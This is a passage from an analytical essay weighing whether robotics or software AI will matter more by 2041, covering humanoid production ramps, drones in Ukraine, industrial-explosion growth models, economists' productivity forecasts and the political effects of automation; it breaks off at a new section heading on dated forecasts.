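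Tesla has the most ambitious plan. In early May 2026 it stopped making two car models at its factory in Fremont, California, and converted their production line to its Optimus humanoid. In August it was building several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers hoped for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla reached hundreds a week about four months after it stopped making cars on the line, which is faster than Epoch's range for conversions, although the line is still unfinished.

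Few of these robots do useful work. Tesla keeps most of them for testing and collecting data. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on tasks that engineers have programmed. The hands break easily, and some suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes. The version Tesla plans to sell still has to pass stricter durability tests.

Tesla announced on 21 October that it had started "early production" of its humanoid robot, Optimus, but didn't say how many it had made. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the line is designed to make a million robots a year and that Musk expects to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Tesla expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus goes into production, but Musk cools expectations"; Yi, 2026). Optimus has about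 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier determines the pace of production.

A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week, or some 50 times the output in August. Even if Tesla multiplied its output by 4.65 every year, as the United States did with synthetic rubber, reaching that rate would take two and a half years. A single factory can grow faster than a national industry, so Musk's schedule isn't impossible, but Tesla has missed earlier dates for Optimus. Tesla would also need enough work for a million robots. Its plan to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" suggests that the software isn't ready for that many customers.

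### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones in Ukraine have gone from workshop to mass use the fastest. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using the picture from an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière report that production began in small workshops and rose to more than two million a year, over 100 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Worldwide growth in their table is much slower, presumably because factories were already making many FPV drones for hobbyists. An FPV drone needs no precision reducers, and people can assemble one on an ordinary workbench.

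An FPV drone also doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Yet they credited small drones with 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. If each drone costs a few hundred dollars, losing four is worthwhile when the fifth disables a tank. Few employers could tolerate a warehouse robot that failed that often. Drones therefore show how fast simple hardware can spread when frequent failure is acceptable, but they are weaker evidence of how fast humanoids could spread.

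Much of this effect doesn't count as robotics under the definition used here, because people were steering most of the drones. Some drones have software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last stretch alone, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that this kind of guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a large gain from a small addition, although developers and armies in a war both have reasons to exaggerate such figures.

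Armies don't always respond to jamming with autonomy, however. Both also use drones that a pilot controls through a thin trailing optical fibre, which can't be jammed. Outsiders can't easily establish how many drones now guide themselves. But the share could rise quickly, because an army that already buys millions of drones needs only better software and a cheap processor in each to make them autonomous. AI in robots could therefore have large effects on military power well before 2041, since these drones don't depend on the factories that humanoids need.

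### Ten million humanoids and the world's work

Ten million humanoids a year could do only a small share of the world's physical work. About 3.6 billion people have jobs. Anthropic estimates that physical tasks take up 46% of working time in the United States, and the share is surely higher in poorer countries, so a reasonable estimate is that the world's physical work amounts to roughly two billion full-time jobs. If each robot did one person's job, ten million would cover 0.5% of that work. If robots lasted five years and output stayed at ten million a year, their number would level off at 50 million, enough to cover 2.5% of the work.

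A large effect by 2041 therefore depends on how fast production grows after 2030. The next table is based on three assumptions: output doubles every two years from then on, each robot lasts five years, and each robot does as much work in a year as one person.

| Humanoids made in 2030 | In use at the end of 2035 | Year they could do 10% of the world's physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (market forecasts) | 8 million | 2045 |
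| 2 million ("clearly achievable" after a shock) | 32 million | 2041 |
| 10 million (top of the plausible range) | 159 million | 2036 |

The first row is fairly close to Omdia's forecast of about 2.6 million humanoids a year by 2035, reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). If a robot did only half a person's work, every date in the last column would be two years later, though longer working hours could bring the dates forward again.

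Other machines would add to these totals. A wheeled robot with two arms needs no leg joints, so the same supply of reducers would be enough for more robots. Driverless cars come from an industry that already makes tens of millions of vehicles a year. Robots would also replace expensive labour first, so 10% of the world's physical work could account for much more than 10% of the wages paid for such work.

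Manufacturing alone would not stop robots from having very large effects by 2041 if they become widely useful by about 2030. In the two scenarios where robots' abilities leap at the end of 2027, they take roughly nine to fourteen years to do 10% of physical work. If the same leap came at the end of 2032 and production took as long to expand, robots would reach that share between about 2041 and 2046.

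## An economy in which robots build robots

Robot production could grow far faster if robots built more robots, a possibility that Epoch AI's estimates leave out. Today a company that buys twice as many machine tools also has to find people to run them. If robots ran the tools, built the factories and mined the ore, an economy could put each year's output into more robots and machines, which would make still more the year after. The result would be an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows very fast because machines build more machines without human labour. This is the strongest argument for the importance of robotics, because an industrial explosion could multiply physical output within a decade, whereas past robots added a fraction of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

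### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that they describe as rough, expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can follow what they do and advise them as they work, while other systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

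2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The second comes from studies in which the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The third assumes that people move into manual work after AI takes over their office jobs.

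The last two factors look too high. Physical tasks already fill 46% of American working time, so doubling that share would take up nearly all of it, and in poorer countries most people already do manual work. On better management, Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026) uses American data in which a factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, and it treats only about a third of the spread between factories as something AI could fix. That suggests a gain of less than 20%, far short of a threefold one. Existing furnaces also couldn't produce ten times as much steel, however well workers were directed.

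In the second stage, robots replace the workers and robot factories build more robot factories. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling in this stage would take about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking. They reason partly from a hypothetical case in which humanoids build new robots and factories without human help. In their appendix, they conclude less firmly with "a few years" and note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years. Over six years, doubling every year multiplies the number of robots by 64, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 8.

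Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate itself to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things from atoms or molecules. Small things can copy themselves quickly (fruit flies can double their numbers in days), so Davidson and Hadshar think the supply of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

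Supporters of this idea also expect an economy in which robots build robots to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to develop more slowly, since robots take far longer to build than software takes to copy. So even they expect software to change the world first, which counts against the claim that robotics will be the most consequential result by 2041.

### Binder's calculation

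Binder's estimate is the most detailed because he starts from what American industries use. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what every industry buys from every other. Each column lists what one industry needs to make a dollar's worth of its product, such as the cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining that a smelter needs to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. The latest full set covers 2017, and Binder's version has 402 industries.

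He replaces the human workers in every recipe with robots and computers, and adds what those cost. He then supposes that people consume nothing and that all output goes into growth. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. On the fastest path all industries grow at the same rate g, and for each good:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + g × capital in use

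A higher g requires the economy to make more new capital every year. The maximum is the highest g at which some mix of industries can still supply enough of everything.

Suppose an economy's only good is machines, and 100 machines can make 80 more a year while 8 of the original machines wear out. After a year there are 172, so the economy grows 72% a year and doubles in about 15 months (log 2 / log 1.72 = 1.28 years). If people take half of the new machines for their own use, only 40 are left to add and 8 still wear out, so the economy grows 32% a year and doubles in about 30 months. Halving reinvestment cuts growth by more than half because just as many machines wear out.

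Using real data, AI Frontiers gives a doubling time of about a year, or 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it lacks the workers to staff additional factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

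Binder's more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), shows how much growth rates depend on the assumptions. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times.

| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours, and all output goes into growth | 15 months |
| Factories run nearly around the clock | 11 months |
| Mining also needs twice as much capital, and new buildings and equipment take time to enter use | 14 months |
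| People also consume more as output grows | 26 months |

The price of robots matters more than the AI Frontiers article implies. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in *Part 1* the same rise lengthens the doubling time at today's factory hours from about 15 months to just over two years. Agility expects its next robot to cost more than ten times Binder's price over its lifetime.

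Growth could also be faster than Binder's main estimate, which is based on the production methods of 2017. Companies chose those methods because labour was expensive. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be a better choice if robot labour were nearly free. When Binder adjusts the methods accordingly in *Part 3*, without assuming any new technology, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. He says that several of these adjustments are uncertain.

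### The first doubling is slow

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast, and changing that takes years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) models this shift industry by industry, keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. In its model, the machinery and metals industries double within months, because the country now makes so little of their products compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital.

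Binder therefore uses energy output as a stand-in for the size of the economy. If half of GDP goes into investment and new capital takes an average of six months to enter use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. In one scenario, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. That is optimistic, but not far from what Epoch AI thinks component makers could support after a surge in demand.

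This is the fastest path open to an imaginary planner who coordinates every industry and keeps factories running day and night. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for scarce machine tools, and Binder expects that competition to raise the prices of physical goods at first. But growth could also be faster than this path, because the economy might have built up more of the right industries by the time full automation became possible, and Binder assumes that technology doesn't improve along the way.

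### Does AGI bring capable robots?

The calculation doesn't show that the necessary AI will exist. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and that he had failed to automate his own job. One person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and Binder would probably agree. He argues in *Part 1* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a judgement about technology rather than economics.

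AGI would also have to produce robots that can do nearly all the work in mines, in factories and on building sites. Binder thinks this work needs much less dexterity than people assume. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and give no sense of touch. Engineers could also redesign the work to need no hands, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robot arm.

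This is a good answer to Brooks's argument about touch, at least for factories. UBTECH's automatic screwdrivers need no hands. But a person with a hook can feel some of the force through the cable and arm, and has a lifetime of experience handling things. GPT-6 Astra is very good at many kinds of mental work but could not get a real robot to insert a plug. An AI could meet most definitions of AGI and still need several years of robot data before it could wire a factory.

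### Tasks that only people can do

People can keep doing any tasks that machines can't. Binder calculates that if humans must still do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. He expects that machines would be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a much slower forecast by treating tasks as "weak links". A car maker with unlimited engines and no tyres can't sell any cars, and they think the whole economy works somewhat like this. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output then rises by this factor:

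(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily an abundance of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes the exponent about 0.43. Automating 95% of tasks then raises output by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6, far below Binder's 20.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the workers. The formula leaves them in their old jobs, whereas Binder moves them all to the remaining 5% of tasks. If they could do those tasks well, the formula would give a gain at least as large as his. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a former lorry driver can rewire an old building or look after a confused patient at night, which are among Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades. Binder can reasonably set aside patient care, since machines can build more machines without nurses, though not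 without electricians.

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP. By the same formula, if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 19%, because physical work would hold back everything else. If they are right about weak links, very large gains in output need robots as well as software.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that their model spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey also wants the model to include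 digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. These criticisms are sensible, but Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

The sceptics have some support from history. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. An ordinary desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the growth rate did not change. Binder answers that none of those inventions let an economy manufacture its own workers. If he is right that this difference is decisive, we can't infer much about what follows from the past 150 years.

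GDP forecasts also measure something different from Binder's physical output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Binder makes no GDP forecast, because goods that machines make in huge quantities would become very cheap and so count for less in GDP. An economy might produce several times as many machines and houses while its GDP rose much less.

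### Energy, minerals and chips

A shortage of minerals seems unlikely to stop an industrial explosion early on. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing everything else much. Copper is one of the harder cases. The ore that mines dig was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, copper mines would be digging ore with about 0.15% and would need roughly 3.3 times as much capital for each ton. Aluminium, which is practically unlimited, could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would be thicker.

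Oil would run short sooner, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the recoverable supply. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Binder calculates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

His treatment of computer chips is less convincing. One reader of *Part 1* argued that factories for advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, because they are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that it could start building more chip factories earlier, but added that he had not investigated this in detail. This gap is important because a product can be a small part of total spending and still hold up everything that contains it.

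### Adoption, rules and demand

Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion but not prevent it. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption is "a rounding error" by comparison. But for a forecast that ends in 2041, a few years could decide the result. Driverless taxis took almost two decades to get from staged traffic to their present scale, which is still small. AGI would presumably shorten that, but mines, power stations and building sites are dangerous too, and their owners would want evidence that robots were safe and reliable.

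Regulation could cause further delay. Binder argues that a ban in one state would only move the factories to a neighboring state, and that a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. Such competition makes a permanent worldwide ban hard to maintain. But local rules can still cause delays beyond their borders, as when California's freeway ban led Waymo to stop its freeway rides nationwide.

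Another objection is that nobody would buy so much output. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty cities. A reader of *Part 1* made the same point by asking who would buy a car every other day.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, so on most timetables people would not run out of uses for goods before 2041. But if robots drive down wages, the people who most need houses may be unable to pay for them unless governments share out the income. Governments and companies could keep investing anyway to stay ahead of rivals, as armies do, but then much of the growth would do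 little for ordinary people.

### What could happen by 2041

The date of AGI matters more than any of Binder's other assumptions. The next table shows American energy output at the start of 2041 compared with its level when AGI arrived. It uses his case with half of GDP invested and a six-month delay, and assumes that every doubling after the second also takes 2.3 years. The last column adds five years for making robots reliable, getting permission and persuading companies to invest.

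| AGI arrives at the start of | If the build-out begins at once | If it begins five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 15 times as much | about 3 times as much |
| 2035 | about 3 times as much | little change |
| 2040 | little change | no effect yet |

If AGI arrives in 2030, robotics would very probably be the most consequential result of AI, even after a five-year delay, because the robots' work counts as robotics no matter what controls them. If AGI arrives in 2035, the outcome depends on a quick start, and even with one, energy output would not have doubled by 2041 under Binder's slower assumptions. If AGI arrives in 2040, there might be a boom in machine building and much excitement by 2041, but the physical economy would be about the same size as before.

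An industrial explosion therefore requires fairly early success both in developing AI and in putting it to use. Its effects would be so large that even a modest chance of it deserves attention, but that doesn't make it the most likely outcome by 2041.

### Military power

Binder uses input-output tables, which American planners took up after the Second World War to study how fast industry could switch to making weapons. An automated economy could produce drones and shells without defence workers and would need fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country with many robots might become stronger than a much larger one without them. Once output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

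A lead would matter less at the beginning, when the first doubling takes more than four years. A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to triple it to match all other countries combined, even if their output didn't grow. In Binder's middle case that would take between five and six years, during which rivals would surely start building too. They could also buy or steal the technology, and a country with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack by one with far more factories.

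The leader in industry might not be the leader in AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one, and whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. China's lead in humanoids and their parts would give it a strong start in an industrial race, even if American companies had better AI models.

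### Citizens the state no longer needs

The political effects inside countries could be as important as those between them. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their rulers. Binder compares a fully automated state to one funded by oil. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore the public, and many do. If robots produced the wealth and fought the wars, any government that controlled them could be in the same position.

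Oil does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are already strong. But Norway still needs its people to work, and an automated state would not. An automated state would also be harder to overthrow, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and robots might not refuse.

This loss of power would probably come later than the economic boom. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, manual workers are still essential and may earn more. Binder also thinks factories might employ more people while the first robots are scarce. If AGI arrived around 2035, most governments would still depend on human labour in 2041, though they might already expect to need much less of it.

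## What AI has done and may do without robots

Software AI starts the period to 2041 with far more users than robotics. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Waymo, which runs one of the most widely used services built on learning robots, provides half a million rides a week. Even if every ride carried a different person, OpenAI would have about 2,400 users for each Waymo passenger.

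Software AI also brings in far more money than robotics. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids, took in 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) in the first nine months of the year, less than Anthropic took in during an average day and a half of the third quarter.

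Revenue is an imperfect measure of importance. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Many people also use chatbots for free, which hardly shows up in GDP. Conventional robots are a large business too. At the prices in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the 600,000 robots that factories installed in 2025 would cost between $26 billion and $53 billion, but most of them depend little on recent AI.

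*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring useful work. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. A client would still have to reject more than half of the work, and the index includes only jobs that people can do remotely.

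Progress in mathematics has been even more dramatic. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer from 1992 to 2025. These proofs will probably add little to GDP by 2041, but they are strong evidence that software AI can do more than routine office work.

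### Why productivity has hardly moved

So far, these abilities barely show in the national statistics. In his Social Europe column *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites a measure of US labour productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, that had grown only 0.2% in a year.

Frey blames a "verification tax". AI can make plausible mistakes, so anyone responsible for the result has to check it. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in customer support, where answers are fairly standard, but in another trial AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

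The programming result no longer reflects what AI can do, but the argument about checking still holds. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, an agent gets it right 41% of the time, and checking takes two hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average project takes 2 + 0.59 × 10 = 7.9 hours, which saves 21%. Using the agent would have wasted time at a 2.5% success rate, but would save 60% at an 80% success rate. Productivity could therefore stay flat for years and then rise quickly, as long as people can check the work much faster than they can do it.

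Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, attributes more of the delay to companies, which have to reorganise their data and their work before AI helps much. Zhao (2026) reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* ("Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to AI's future") his estimate that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That is almost five times the contribution Graetz and Michaels found for robots.

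That figure may be too high, partly because Claude's users aren't typical workers. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, about 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and people in physical jobs were under-represented. Field trials also find much smaller time savings than Anthropic has estimated from conversations with Claude.

### Acemoglu's 1%

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the study of robots in American towns. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a short formula:

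productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He assumes that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of the economy (0.20 × 0.23). If AI saves around 15% of the cost of each task, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade. Extra investment brings the gain in GDP to about 1%, according to MIT Sloan's summary.

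The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs now look low. Acemoglu first circulated the paper in 2024, before agents could do much paid work, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. But doubling one input only doubles the result. To raise productivity by 10%, AI would have to cut costs by, for example, a third across 30% of the economy.

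Critics object more strongly to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but omits the most important ways AI could affect it. A Marginal Revolution blog post, also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), points out that Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years. This is reasonable in a ten-year forecast, but it makes the estimate much less useful for 2041, because those gains would have seven more years to appear.

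Earlier forecasts were far higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023, an estimate by Goldman Sachs of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek of 2.8 points. Over ten years, these would compound to about 16% and 32%.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek has since worked with Charles Jones, of the "weak links" argument, on a model that can produce both low and high results. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from much the same sum as Acemoglu:

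productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers, m is the share of their tasks that AI affects, d is how often people use it for those tasks, and a is the logarithmic gain from each use. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it 40% of the time, and a is 0.45, which means about 57% more output for the same cost. The productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

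GDP rises by more than this because automation makes investment more profitable, so companies buy more computers and other capital. The model also includes office and professional workers who lose their jobs and have to look for other kinds of work. Some of them are unemployed for a while because their wages fall slowly and because it takes time to change occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician.

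| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

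If robots kept adding to productivity at their old rate, they would raise it by almost 6% by 2041. Software AI would have a larger effect than that by 2030 in the middle scenario, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. Anthropic sells software AI, so it has an interest in how important people think the technology will be. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

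The extreme scenario would disrupt jobs and wages far more than robots have so far. Robots have mostly harmed factory workers, but in this scenario office workers would lose about as much income as other workers gain. Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that workers as a group would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income would fall from 60% to 45%, but GDP would be 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60.

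That result depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If capital is scarcer than Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario could be 9% lower than without AI, instead of 10% higher.

The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they assume no rapid advances in robotics, so they can't show whether software would still be ahead in 2041. But they suggest software could make robots more attractive to buy. The extreme scenario implies that the cost of a manual worker would rise from $30 to $40 an hour. Agility's next robot would then become cheaper than a worker at 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time shift, instead of 2,700, assuming it works as fast as a person.

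### How far software could go alone

Even if software AI became perfect, the physical work it can't do would still limit the economy. In Anthropic's study of robots, physical tasks make up 46% of working time. If the economy needs physical and other work in fixed proportions, labour is the only limit on output, and workers can move to any job, then automating all non-physical work would raise output to at most about 2.2 times its current level.

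If AI did all the non-physical work at no cost, everyone could do physical work. The economy would have 1 / 0.46 times as much physical labour, so output could rise to about 2.2 times its old level. If robots did all the physical work instead and AI did nothing else, everyone could move to the other 54%, and output could rise to 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85, times its old level. If machines did both, labour would no longer limit output, but energy, materials and the machines themselves still would.

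If workers could not change jobs, automating only one side of the work would not raise output. Twice as many architects' drawings don't produce any more houses if the number of builders stays the same.

Real economies are more flexible than this. A firm might use better software to plan deliveries and need fewer drivers, or people might buy more films and fewer cars. The σ in Jones and Tonetti's formula, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, measures this flexibility. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses it in the same way. If people must still do a share h of the work and can all move to it, output can rise by this factor:

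(1 / h)^(1 / (1 − σ))

If they stay in their old jobs, the exponent is σ / (1 − σ), as before. The table gives the greatest possible output as a multiple of today's.

| σ | Software does all non-physical work, workers move | Same, workers stay | Robots do all physical work, workers move | Same, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
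| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 4.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software has the higher ceiling in every row that has one, because 54% of working time isn't physical. The advantage would be larger if the calculation used wages instead of hours, since office work tends to pay more. But software can't do all of that 54%, some of which depends on people dealing with each other in person.

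This bottleneck, often used as an argument for robotics, may not matter much by 2041. Even in the strictest case where workers can move, software would have to add more than five percentage points to growth every year for fifteen years to reach the ceiling of 2.2. Difficulty in changing jobs seems likely to cause trouble much sooner.

How important each technology seems also depends on which arrives first. By Anthropic's estimates, language models can do roughly 46% of today's work and robots another 34%. If production requires tasks in fixed proportions and workers can move to the tasks that remain, automating only the language models' share would raise output to about 1.85 times its present level, and automating only the robots' share would raise it to about 1.5 times. Automating both would leave people with 20% of the work and raise output to five times its present level. Robots would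 therefore multiply output by about 1.5 if they arrived first and by about 2.7 if they arrived after software.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a growth model in which automation of physical work comes long after automation of mental work. In its example, computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, or around 2117. Those dates follow from the model's assumptions. Computing power grows about 22% a year in the model, so a gap of 80 years means that an hour of physical work needs about ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work. Today's robots give little reason to expect so large a difference, since π0.7 runs on one chip and ScaleVLA needs only four. Robots mostly lack data, touch and reliability, and engineers may solve those problems well before 2117, though perhaps not by 2041.

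### Better research

Software AI could also matter by speeding up research, including research on robots. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, however, AI raises the economy's stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Their model gives research the same slowly rising share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases research spending only by making the economy richer. New ideas also become harder to find and accumulate slowly. If this increase in spending lasted, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades.

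This estimate is probably too low. In the model, AI helps research only by making the economy richer, and new ideas don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer told them that AI might speed up technology much more.

They also argue that physical tasks hold research back, and the record in mathematics fits this argument fairly well. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check many proofs within hours. In medicine, by contrast, a model might design a thousand promising drugs in a week, but people still have to make them and test them on patients. If design takes two years of a twelve-year process, making it instant shortens the process by only a sixth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which studies AI in research and development, describes growth models in which such weak links limit growth even when AI helps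 produce new ideas.

Robot research falls somewhere in between. A language model can write control software and test it in simulation almost without limit, but someone still has to run the software on a real robot hand to see whether the hand breaks. Small drones may benefit sooner, because an army can learn within days whether new guidance software works.

Research also makes it hard to divide the credit between software and robotics. Suppose software AI solves enough engineering problems for a reliable household robot to go on sale in 2034 instead of 2042. Under the rule set out at the beginning, everything those robots do until 2041 counts for robotics, although none of it would have happened by then without the software. And if robots took over the laboratory work on a new drug, some of the credit for the drug would move from software to robotics, even if the same AI model would have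 designed it either way.

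## Dated forecasts and how they have held up

Any verdict for 2041 depends heavily on whether a reliable household robot goes on sale in 2034 or in 2042. Roboticists, executives, banks and amateur forecasters have all published dates for such machines. Enough of those dates have passed to show whose forecasts tend to be too early or too late, and roughly by how much.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

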